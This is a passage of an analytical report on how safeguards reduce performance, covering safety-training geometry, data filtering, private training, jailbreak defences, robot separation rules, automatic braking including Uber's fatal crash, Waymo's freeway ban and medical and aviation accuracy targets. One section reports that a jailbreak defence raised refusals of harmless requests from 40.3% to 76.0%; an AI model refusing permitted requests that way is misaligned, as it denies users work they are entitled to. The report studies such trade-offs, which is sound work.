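Here *v* is the safety direction, a vector of length 1, and P_C projects it onto the capability space. The rate is 0 if *v* is perpendicular to every capability direction and 1 if *v* lies entirely within the capability space. With a single capability, the rate is the squared cosine of the angle between the safety and capability directions.

Take a space of two dimensions in which moving right improves arithmetic, and the safety direction is (−0.6, 0.8), up and to the left. Its shadow on the arithmetic axis has length 0.6, so the tax rate is 0.36. Suppose that training can move the model by a distance of 1:

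| Movement | Safety gained | Change in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Straight along the safety direction | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| Turned partly towards vertical | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| Straight up | 0.80 | 0 |

Moving straight up keeps 80% of the safety gain and loses no arithmetic. In general, a developer can keep √(1 − τ) of the gain without any loss. Arithmetic falls fastest near full safety, and going from 0.90 to 1.00 loses twice as much as going from 0.80 to 0.90. A developer who reports only that full safety training would lose 0.60 has left out the options that lose less.

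The squaring in this definition removes the sign, so a safety direction of (0.6, 0.8) also has a tax rate of 0.36, although moving along it would improve arithmetic. Young says that at a rate of 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability, but by the paper's own equations this is true only if the two directions are opposed. If they coincide, safety and capability rise together. The rate is better read as a measure of how strongly safety and capability are linked. A developer would also need the sign to know whether to expect a loss.

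Young also predicts how the tax changes with model size. Some overlap arises because a small model has to pack many unrelated features into few dimensions, and this overlap should shrink as models grow. With 40 unrelated capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, it would add about 40/4,000, or 0.01, to the tax rate. Other overlap comes from the tasks themselves and will remain however large the model is. For example, persuasion and manipulation both require a writer to model the reader's beliefs. A company could tell which kind of overlap it has by measuring the tax on each task across models of several sizes.

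The analysis assumes that safety and capability behave like straight directions and that training changes the model only slightly. It covers average inputs, so it doesn't describe attacks designed to find a model's worst case. It also takes the safety direction as given, although finding the right one may be the harder problem.

Young reports no experiments, but shows that several earlier findings fit the geometry, while conceding that they would also fit any theory that allows degrees of conflict. A proper test would measure the angles in an untrained model, predict the loss on each task, and then train the model.

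Existing results bear on the theory only indirectly. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) looked for a separate set of safety directions in the changes that training makes to a model's weights and found none. Harmful and helpful training changed the weights along strongly overlapping directions. This counts against methods that try to isolate safety in the weights, but Young's theory concerns representations, so it could still be correct. Young's formula describes the best that training could do, and the experiment by Xie and colleagues suggests that actual training can do much worse. The original and rewritten data in that experiment taught the same refusals, yet one did far more damage, presumably because it also moved the model in directions that safety didn't require.

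Some evidence supports the prediction that training harms some skills more than others. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to prefer detailed analytical answers about company filings and correct choices of software tool. Accuracy fell by 0.6 points at extracting facts, by 3.5 points at writing software commands, and by 30 points at sorting requests into five categories, a task that calls for a one-label answer. This preference training had no safety aim, but safety training often uses the same technique.

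### Data filtering, private training and training against attacks

Developers can also build a safeguard into a model by leaving hazardous material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Someone who wants dangerous help from such a model can often train away its refusals, but would have to teach it knowledge it never acquired.

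Filtering training data lowers a model's performance when it removes useful documents by mistake. Suppose a collection of 10 million documents contains 1,000 hazardous ones, and a filter catches them all but also removes 1% of the rest. It would discard about 100 harmless documents for every hazardous one. If most of these came from biology and chemistry, the model's average score might barely change while its biology got noticeably worse, so the developer should test those subjects separately. To measure the loss, the developer can compare the filtered model with one trained from scratch on the same total amount of text from the unfiltered collection. Developers who can't afford to do this for a large model can train a pair of small ones, one with filtering and one without.

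Differentially private training protects the people whose data a model learns from. It limits how much any one example can change the weights and adds random noise, so that the model reveals little about whether a particular example was in the data. A smaller value of the parameter ε means stronger protection. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a model with 1 billion weights trained this way from the start, on the same mixture of data as the company's Gemma 2 models. Its developers acknowledge that private models are still less useful than non-private ones.

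It is hard to tell from finished models how much differential privacy reduces performance. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma had an average factual accuracy of 43.2% on questions about AI, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B. But Gemma 3 is from a later generation, so privacy may not account for the whole gap.

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares the same models after fine-tuning, the last stage of training, with and without privacy protection. The comparison used three fine-tuning runs for each version and tested the models on tasks including MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

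| Model | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 87.2% | 79.6% | 78.9% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 59.9% | 37.7% | 36.3% |

Gemma 2 lost 7.6 points when privacy was turned on at ε = 8 and only 0.7 more at the much stricter ε = 3. A developer who can accept the first loss therefore has little performance reason to refuse the stricter setting. VaultGemma lost over 22 points and ended up barely better than guessing among three answers. Repeated runs differed by far less than these losses, so the losses are real, but their size depends heavily on the model.

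Another approach is to train a model on jailbreaks, requests worded to get round its refusals. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several such defences on the same models. On Llama 3 8B, a method called representation bending cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 13.7% to 5.5%. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell only from 75.8% to 75.1%. But the model refused 76.0% of harmless requests that looked alarming, up from 40.3%, a loss that a developer who tested only mathematics would have missed.

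Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's representations, where harmless but alarming requests lie close to harmful ones, so training the model to refuse the harmful requests also makes it refuse the harmless ones nearby. Their method gives less weight to the harmful examples that most resemble harmless requests. It cut successful attacks to 8.6% and refusals of the harmless requests to 25.4%, making the model both safer and more useful on these tests than the original. Part of that gain may be specific to the tests, because the method used sample requests from the OR-Bench collection, and refusals fell sharply on OR-Bench's own test and on another set, but not on a third.

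### How to tell a real fall from noise

Zhang and colleagues also ran six standard tests of ability, and their results show how easily a reader can misjudge a change in score. Each score comes with a ± figure, one standard error. Squaring the two standard errors, adding them and taking the square root gives the standard error of the difference, and so the 95% interval:

| Model and defence | Test | Before | After | Fall, in points | 95% interval |
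|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | GSM8K | 75.82 ± 1.18 | 75.66 ± 1.18 | 0.2 | −3.1 to 3.4 |
| Llama 3, direct preference optimisation | TruthfulQA | 47.25 ± 1.75 | 43.33 ± 1.73 | 3.9 | −0.9 to 8.7 |
| Llama 3, task arithmetic | GSM8K | 75.82 ± 1.18 | 71.49 ± 1.24 | 4.3 | 1.0 to 7.7 |
| Mistral, Zhang and colleagues' method | HellaSwag | 83.73 ± 0.37 | 81.30 ± 0.39 | 2.4 | 1.4 to 3.5 |

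The 2.4-point fall on HellaSwag is better established than the 3.9-point fall on TruthfulQA, because HellaSwag has many more questions. The HellaSwag fall also contradicts the paper's statement that the method lowers no score by more than 1.5%. The measured change with circuit breakers is tiny, but the true loss could be over three points. A paired test would narrow the uncertainty intervals for all these changes, but it requires the models' answers to individual questions.

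Seven defences and six tests give 42 comparisons for each model, so chance alone could produce about one fall that looks significant. A fall is more likely to be real if it appears on several related tests or in more than one model.

The ± figures also don't measure how much the score would change if somebody repeated the training. The paper describes them as the variation between three runs, but for GSM8K they match what the number of questions alone would produce. With 1,319 questions and a score of 75.82%, the standard error is √(0.7582 × 0.2418 / 1,319), or 1.18 points. Variation between training runs can matter more. In the work by Xie and colleagues, training on 600 unrewritten examples appears to have left accuracy at 16.4% in one experiment and 29.0% in another.

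Yuan dealt with this by repeating the training eight times and setting a 5-point margin beforehand. The 0.6-point fall in extracting facts passed, but the 3.5-point fall in writing commands failed because its interval extended beyond the margin. Yuan chose the margin by judgement, so passing doesn't show that any user would accept a 5-point loss.

Scoring can also make performance seem to drop when it hasn't. Partway through Yuan's training, measured accuracy at extracting facts fell to 61.6% because the model had begun to shorten section names, such as "Item 1" to "1", and the scoring program marked the short forms as wrong. When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.

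## Safety margins in robots and vehicles

A robot arm can't stop the instant a person walks towards it, because its sensors, controller and brakes all take time to respond. Engineers allow for these delays, and for sensor errors, with a safety margin, which may be a longer distance, a lower speed or earlier braking. Each of these usually means the machine does less work. Engineers can calculate much of that loss before they build anything, which is rarely possible with safety training.

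### The separation rule for robots near people

The international standards body ISO set out the usual rule in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016). If a robot must not touch anyone while it is moving, it has to start stopping when a person is still at least this far away:

required distance = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + S_s + A

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the reaction time before braking starts, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and S_s is the distance it covers while stopping. A is an allowance for errors in the measured positions and for how far somebody can reach into the zone before the sensor detects them. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the calculation uses a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the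 main safety standard for industrial robots, refines the calculation (Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*).

Suppose a robot moves at 1.0 m/s, stops in 0.3 seconds and travels 0.15 m while stopping, with allowances of 0.2 m. A simple laser scanner gives it a reaction time of 0.1 seconds. The owner replaces the scanner with an AI system that recognises people in camera images, and the reaction time rises to 0.3 seconds.

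| Part of the distance | Reaction in 0.1 s | Reaction in 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot moves while it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.30 m |
| Robot moves while it stops | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Allowances | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Required distance | 1.09 m | 1.61 m |

The person and the robot both keep moving during the delay, so at these speeds each extra tenth of a second adds 26 cm to the distance needed between them.

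Leaving out part of the delay can make a robot look much safer than it is. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), a survey of sensors, calculates that a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s needs to stay only 0.236 m from a person. The example uses a reaction time of 4 milliseconds, which is two cycles of the robot's controller, and states that it leaves out the allowances that depend on the sensor. It also assumes that the arm travels 5 cm while stopping in a tenth of a second, although an arm that slowed steadily would travel 25 cm. With steady braking and a camera system that takes another 0.1 seconds to detect the person, the distance would be about 1.1 m.

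### From distance to lost output

Suppose that workers use an aisle 1.45 m from the robot. With the scanner, the robot ignored them. With the AI system, each passer-by enters the 1.61 m zone and stops the robot, even though nobody means to approach it. The owner could instead run the robot more slowly, which shortens the required distance. If 60 people an hour use the aisle, each stop costs ten seconds, and the robot's work consists entirely of movement, the options are:

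| Robot speed | Required distance | Stops per hour | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 1.61 m | 60 | 17% |
| 0.8 m/s | 1.40 m | 0 | 20% |
| 0.48 m/s | 1.09 m | 0 | 52% |

If the owner kept the old 1.09 m zone, the AI system would halve the robot's output, so the owner might reject the system. But most of that loss comes from the choice of zone. Accepting the stops would reduce output by only 17%, and if more than 72 people an hour used the aisle, slowing the robot to 0.8 m/s would be better.

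Bajrami and colleagues, at a Fraunhofer research institute in Germany, use data to choose the safety zone. A camera records where people walk over several shifts. For each zone that satisfies the separation rule, a program replays those paths, counts the stops the zone would have caused, and adds up the time lost to stops and lower speeds. In one factory cell, the method led to a proposal to shorten the safety distance from 1.744 m to 1.435 m. Across two cells, productivity rose by 9% on average. Confidentiality agreements kept the data private, so outsiders can't check how much of the 9% was ordinary variation between shifts.

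The camera only informs the proposal, which a safety engineer has to review. If the camera miscounts people, the factory may get a less productive zone, but the certified scanner still stops the robot.

Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit what collaborative robots can achieve. The 9% gain suggests that some of the loss comes from how companies apply the standards. Many owners size the zone once, for the worst case, and never revisit it. The two factories were reluctant to change an approved safety design because any change requires a new risk assessment. Only 32% of the companies surveyed thought it worthwhile to reassess a robot already in operation.

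### What better sensing can recover

Better sensing can shorten the distance without reducing protection. If engineers cut the AI system's reaction time back to 0.1 seconds, the robot would regain its full speed and the use of 52 cm of floor. More precise position measurements would reduce the allowances. A system that measured how fast people were moving could stop treating everyone as if they were walking straight at the robot, but it would still have to allow for a standing person taking a sudden step.

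*Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes a robot that tracks points on a person's body and on its own arm instead of monitoring a fixed zone. It slows when the person comes within 1.58 m and stops when their head comes within 0.85 m, which restricted its work less than a conventional stop zone did. Scalera and colleagues, whose work Bajrami and colleagues cite, developed a method that recalculates the zone as the robot moves. They reported task times up to 60.8% shorter than with a fixed zone and up to 26.5% shorter than with a comparable moving zone. These gains come from simulations or laboratory tests that assume the system can always locate the person.

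Factories can't assume that. The formula covers late detection and small position errors, but no distance protects a person the detector never registers. A US expert committee concludes in the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers must plan for its errors. An owner who replaces a scanner with an AI detector therefore has to measure how often the detector misses people as well as how quickly it reacts. Keeping the scanner as a backup would limit the harm from a miss, but the robot would also stop for whatever the scanner detected.

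### When automatic braking adds danger

A vehicle's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. At a firm deceleration of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 m to stop from 31 mph and 55 m from 62 mph, not counting reaction time. To prevent collisions at 62 mph, an automatic braking system must therefore decide whether to brake from much further away, when its sensor readings are less reliable and the driver may still change lanes. If it brakes on weaker evidence, it prevents more collisions but also brakes more often for shadows, road signs or cars that were never in the way.

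A needless stop by a factory robot wastes a few seconds. Needless hard braking on a busy road can cause a crash, because the driver behind may not react in time. In this invented example, a fleet of cars could use any of three settings, and one in 200 needless brakings leads to a rear-end crash:

| When the system brakes | Crashes prevented | Needless hard brakings | Crashes caused | Net reduction |
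|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 4,000 | 20,000 | 100 | 3,900 |
| Earlier | 4,600 | 100,000 | 500 | 4,100 |
| Earliest | 4,800 | 400,000 | 2,000 | 2,800 |

Moving from the late setting to the earlier one prevents 600 more crashes and causes 400 more, which is worthwhile if the crashes are equally serious. Moving to the earliest setting prevents another 200 and causes 1,500 more. A larger margin makes people less safe once the extra interventions cause more harm than they prevent, and a developer can find that point only by counting both the harm prevented and the harm caused.

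The severity of a needless intervention matters as well as its frequency. The National Academies committee suggests that a vehicle that can't identify an object 100 m ahead should slow down and move closer, which may let it recognise the object. If the object is a plastic bag, the passengers have lost a few seconds. A vehicle that waits to identify the object before slowing may have to brake hard.

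### Uber's suppressed braking

In March 2018, a test car controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had designed the system to hold back emergency braking for one second. During that second, the system checked whether the hazard was real and looked for a way round it, and the human operator could take over. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms might cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

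The car's sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design didn't allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her earlier positions and lost track of where she was heading. The table estimates how hard the car would have had to brake to stop before reaching her, based on the speeds and distances in the NTSB's report.

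| Time before impact | What the system did | Distance left | Steady braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Detected an object and called it a vehicle | 107 m | 1.8 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Classified it as a bicycle, not in the car's path | about 50 m | about 4 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an emergency and held back braking | about 22 m | about 8.5 m/s² |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | about 3.5 m | over 40 m/s² |

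The road surface allowed braking at about 9 m/s², but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s². By the time the system recognised the emergency, it could no longer stop in time within that limit. It could still have slowed down, but Uber had designed it not to brake at its maximum merely to make a collision less severe. In *Uber Self-Driving Car That Struck, Killed Pedestrian Wasn’t Set to Stop*, Dr Humphreys of the UT Radionavigation Laboratory used the 1.3 seconds given in the preliminary accident report to estimate that the car could have slowed from 43 to 24 mph. An impact at 24 mph has less than a third of the energy of one at 43 mph.

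Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In the 17 cases, braking delayed the car long enough for her to walk clear, which shows why braking can save someone even when it starts too late to stop the car. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

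Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies during the system's braking delay. The system did not alert her when the delay began, and she was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. According to Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*, the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It also found that Uber had not done enough to counter people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The braking delay was therefore one of several causes. As with the British police searches, an organisation kept a weaker automatic safeguard and relied on a human check to make up for it.

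Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. That count doesn't show how many of the 25 followed needless braking, since drivers also hit cars that have stopped for good reason. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe test route about 50,000 times, so engineers could have gotten better evidence by replaying recordings with the delay removed and counting how often the car would have braked hard unnecessarily.

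After the crash, Uber changed the system to brake as hard as its limit allowed even when braking couldn't prevent a collision. It also made the system keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. The second change could improve both safety and comfort, because a system that recognises a hazard five seconds ahead can brake gently, and gentle braking does little harm if the alarm is false.

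### The dispute over the US braking rule

In May 2024 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, required automatic emergency braking on all new cars and light trucks from September 2029. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the requirements. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. It must also brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph when a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. NHTSA estimates that these requirements would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. The text in the Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), also includes a requirement on false activation, so a manufacturer can't comply by making the brakes respond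 to everything.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers including General Motors, Toyota and Volkswagen, sued in January 2025 to stop the automatic emergency braking rule. It called the rule "practically impossible with available technology", according to Claims Journal's *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). The Alliance's president had also complained that the rule would frustrate drivers and make vehicles more expensive without really improving safety. Consumer Reports replied in *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* that NHTSA had already shown the standard was feasible.

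These objections need different evidence. One production car that passed every test would refute the claim that the rule is impossible, but it wouldn't show how often that car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic. A system that passes a short set of false-activation tests may still do so once in 50,000 miles. To measure this, carmakers would have to report false activations per million miles, and the crashes that followed, for systems tuned to meet the rule.

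The court put the case on hold in February 2025. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031 for major carmakers and September 2032 for small manufacturers. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. It also asks for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless the agency adopts the proposal.

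The tests support the carmakers' claim that many current cars don't meet the requirements. They are weaker evidence that carmakers need until 2031, because a manufacturer has little reason to sell a fully compliant car four years before the deadline. Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. If NHTSA's estimate of the benefits is right, the delay will lead to more deaths, although some carmakers will probably improve their brakes before they have to.

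### Limits on where a vehicle may drive

An operator can also add a margin by keeping a system away from conditions it may not be able to handle. In Tempe, for example, Uber's test cars stayed off highways and below 45 mph. Such limits reduce performance because the system can't make some trips and makes others more slowly.

On 11 November 2026, California barred the driverless taxi company Waymo from running its cars on freeways without a driver. Three of its cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and in a separate incident one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. The company says there were no collisions or injuries. Its cars still provide more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

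Waymo offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas before pausing them, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). To measure the effect of the pause, the company would need to know how many requested trips had used freeways, how many of those riders now cancel, and how much longer the others travel. If 12 of every 100 trips had used a freeway, and nine of those 12 riders now accept a street route that takes 15 minutes longer, a count of completed trips would show a loss of only 3% and omit more than two hours of extra travel.

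Waymo's history shows that a city taxi service can work without freeways. The company carried no passengers on California freeways until November 2025, and eight of its 13 service areas have never had freeway rides. Freeway access makes the service better, especially for long trips.

Waymo would lose fewer trips if it kept its cars on freeways and had them avoid only construction zones, but the cars would then have to recognise those zones, which they had failed to do. The National Academies committee warns more generally that a system relying on error-prone perception to detect when it is leaving its permitted conditions will sometimes miss the change. A ban on all freeways is cruder but more reliable, since a car needs only a map to follow it. Waymo had already tried a narrower remedy after similar incidents in May. It paused freeway rides, made corrections and began restoring the rides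 in late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

Waymo can reply that its cars are safer than human drivers. Over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, it reports 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. If the 82% figure held on freeways, an ordinary taxi would be more than five times as likely to be in an injury crash on each mile, and passengers switching to taxis during the pause could suffer more injuries than the pause prevented. But the overall average is weak evidence about freeways, where passenger service was only months old in June, and weaker evidence about construction zones, where one mistake at high speed could kill several workers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may not reflect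 the cars now on the road. More relevant figures would be injury crashes per freeway mile with the current software, and the number of construction zones the cars passed correctly for each one they entered by mistake.

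## Working out the performance that the purpose requires

To judge whether a system can lose the performance that a safeguard takes away, the developer needs to know both the size of the loss and the level of performance that the system's purpose requires. The required level is easy to confuse with the level the system reaches now or the level its makers would like. Present performance depends on the data, computing power and time that the developer happened to have. If retraining raises a tool's score from 92% to 94%, its users need no more from it than they did before, so 94% can't have become the minimum.

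### The goals of an eye-screening trial

IDx-DR is an AI system that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the system decides on its own whether the patient should see a specialist. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested it on 900 people at ten US clinics in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018). The trial led the FDA to authorise IDx-DR, which was the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine.

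| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Measured result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues report that the system exceeded its goals. The measured results did, but the confidence interval for sensitivity starts at 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could be below the 85% goal. The trial established that sensitivity is above 75%. A developer who cited it as evidence that eye screening requires 87% sensitivity, or even 85%, would be mistaking the measured result or the goal for a requirement.

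According to the paper, the goals reflected "anticipated enrollment numbers, and pre-specified regulatory requirements". The number of people a company can recruit affects what a trial can prove, but it doesn't affect how many cases of eye disease a clinic can acceptably miss. The paper does explain that the two measures matter differently because a missed case endangers the patient, whereas a needless referral leads to an examination by a specialist, who would then not treat a healthy eye.

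AEYE-DS, a rival system for the same purpose, had different goals of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that it reached 93% and 91% in the first of three trials. The difference in goals suggests that the purpose alone did not determine them. Regulators may have become more demanding as the technology improved, or the companies may have negotiated different terms.

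Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the maker of AEYE-DS, also refer to a "meaningful threshold of 90%" and criticise earlier systems for falling below it. They don't derive the figure from what patients or clinics need, and it lies between the sensitivities of IDx-DR and AEYE-DS, so it is better read as what a maker wants. Their first trial doesn't prove that AEYE-DS meets the threshold, since the interval for sensitivity runs from 83% to 97%.

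The maker of IDx-DR later accepted lower performance itself. Many poorer clinics couldn't afford the original desktop camera or find room for it, so the company adapted the system to a cheaper handheld one, which photographs less of the retina and at lower contrast. In *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2024) found a sensitivity of 81.5% with the new camera, compared with 87.2% in the original trial. They calculate that the cheaper version would still find more patients overall if clinics used it at least 1.07 times as much. The original finds about 87 of every 100 patients with the disease, and the new version finds as many if it screens 107 such patients. If the company had required 87.2% sensitivity, it would have rejected the cheaper camera. The new trial measured accuracy rather than uptake, so it didn't show that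 clinics will use the cheaper version more.

The loss was also larger for sight-threatening disease than the average shows. The handheld version caught it in 46 of 60 eyes, whereas the original had caught it in 47 of 51 patients. According to Abràmoff and colleagues, none of the 14 missed eyes needed immediate treatment, so the misses are less alarming. But a single required level for all cases would let a system make up for missed severe disease by finding more mild disease. The National Academies committee recommends much lower error rates where an error would do the most harm.

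### Working down from a tolerable failure rate

The IBM developer who wanted at least 80% from an IT agent cited cascading errors as the reason. If a task takes ten steps and any failure ruins it, each step must succeed 97.8% of the time for the task to succeed 80% of the time. A safeguard that lowered each step's success rate from 99% to 98% would lower the task's from 90.4% to 81.7%, which is still enough.

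Aviation engineers reason in the same direction, but they start from how often regulators allow a failure to happen. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the method for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign:

1. The engineers rate how serious a failure of the warning would be. They rate it as minor, because the pilots are also watching for signs. US aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours.
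2. They divide this allowance among the parts that could fail. The AI component, which has to recognise the signs, may miss one on 4 flights in 10,000. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 for each taxi operation.
3. They work out what a failure of the component consists of. It examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and reports a sign if it detects one in at least six. It therefore fails if it misses the sign in seven or more.
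4. They calculate how often it may miss the sign in a single image.

If *m* is the chance of a miss in one image, and the misses are independent, the last step uses the binomial formula:

chance of failure = Σ C(12, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)¹²⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 12

C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 12 images the component misses. The chance of failure stays within 2 in 10,000 as long as *m* is below about 12.4%. Pai sets the limit for *m* at 10%, which lowers the chance of failure to about 1 in 20,000. A detector with only 90% sensitivity on each image can therefore be good enough for a system that has to recognise 99.98% of signs.

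The performance a component needs depends on the rest of the design. Suppose pilots complain about false warnings, and the engineers decide the component must detect a sign in eight images instead of six. With the same detector, the chance of missing a sign rises to 0.43%, more than 20 times the allowance. To meet the allowance again, they would need a detector that misses the sign in only about 5% of images. The National Academies committee describes the accuracy target for a component as a trade-off between the cost of collecting more data, the resulting error rate, and the cost of dealing with errors elsewhere in the design. A developer who says a safeguard would leave one component too inaccurate should therefore explain why another part of the system couldn't make up for it.

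The weakest step is the assumption that misses are independent. Consecutive images of the same sign are very similar, so glare that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. Suppose glare makes the detector miss the sign in all 12 images on 1% of approaches, and on the other 99% it misses 9% of images at random. Its average miss rate is 9.9%, which meets the 10% requirement, but it misses at least one sign in 100, about 50 times the allowance. Pai accepts that the images aren't independent and argues that the assumption is good enough for setting requirements if engineers verify those requirements on realistic data. To do that, engineers have to measure how often the system misses whole signs. They would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 2 signs in 10,000.

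Pai's calculation also leaves out false warnings, a limitation acknowledged in the paper, which makes the requirements too optimistic. An earlier analysis of the same system used a rougher formula, which allowed the detector to miss 19% of images when five detections were enough, compared with roughly 17% under Pai's formula. But the starting figure affects the result most. The allowance of one failure in 1,000 flight hours assumes that pilots are watching for signs, and an aircraft without a pilot would need a much stricter allowance. Aviation regulators publish tolerable failure rates for each degree of harm. Developers of chatbots or hiring tools have no such table, so they would have to justify a starting figure before doing the calculation.

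### Comparing with whoever does the job now

Many developers instead ask how well people, or an older system, already do the task. How well the new system must perform by comparison depends on its role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while other people see a dermatologist only if their general practitioner (GP) finds a suspicious mole. An AI system that replaced the yearly examinations would have to outperform dermatologists. One that supplemented GP visits for everybody else might be useful with lower performance. They add that a triage tool may not need to be as accurate as the procedure it replaces, if it directs specialists to the patients who are more likely to have cancer.

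It can be hard to find out how well people do. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists looking for diabetic retinopathy with standard instruments caught 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. IDx-DR could lose 54 percentage points of sensitivity and still match an ophthalmologist if the standard is 33%, but only 14 if it is 73%. The developer's choice of study therefore largely determines the required level. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also ask whether to compare the system with an average person or the best one.

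A fair comparison gives both sides the same cases. In the 2024 trial, experts at a specialist reading centre examined the images from the handheld camera, as the AI system did:

| | Diseased eyes caught | Healthy eyes correctly cleared | Needless referrals per 1,000 healthy eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 79.6% | 88.4% | 116 |
| Expert readers | 67.2% | 99.8% | 2 |

The AI system found more disease than people did but raised far more false alarms. A developer could cite the first result to claim that it exceeds human performance, and a critic could cite the second to claim that it falls short. The comparison alone doesn't determine whether the system has to beat people on every measure or only on the most important one.

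The two figures being compared also need to be measured against the same standard. The AI system's sensitivity was 79.6% when the researchers checked it against high-quality photographs of a larger area of the retina, together with scans of retinal thickness. It was 97.3% when they checked it against the experts' reading of the handheld images. Only the first, stricter standard counted disease outside the handheld image as a miss. If a developer compared the 97.3% with the ophthalmologists' 73%, which was measured against a standard like the stricter one, most of the apparent advantage would come from the difference in standards.

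Sometimes an AI system would do a job that nobody does now. Fewer than half of people with diabetes have eye examinations as often as doctors recommend. For someone who would otherwise go unexamined, a system less accurate than an ophthalmologist may still be a great improvement, as long as a negative result doesn't discourage them from seeing one. But matching current practice isn't always enough. If doctors really miss two thirds of cases, a system that missed as many would preserve a serious failure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also mention arguments for holding AI to a higher standard than people, because its decisions can be harder to contest and it may be biased.

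### Starting from what staff can act on

A warning is useful only if somebody has time to respond to it. If staff can handle a known number of cases, the highest tolerable false positive rate is:

(cases staff can handle − true cases the system finds) / people without the condition

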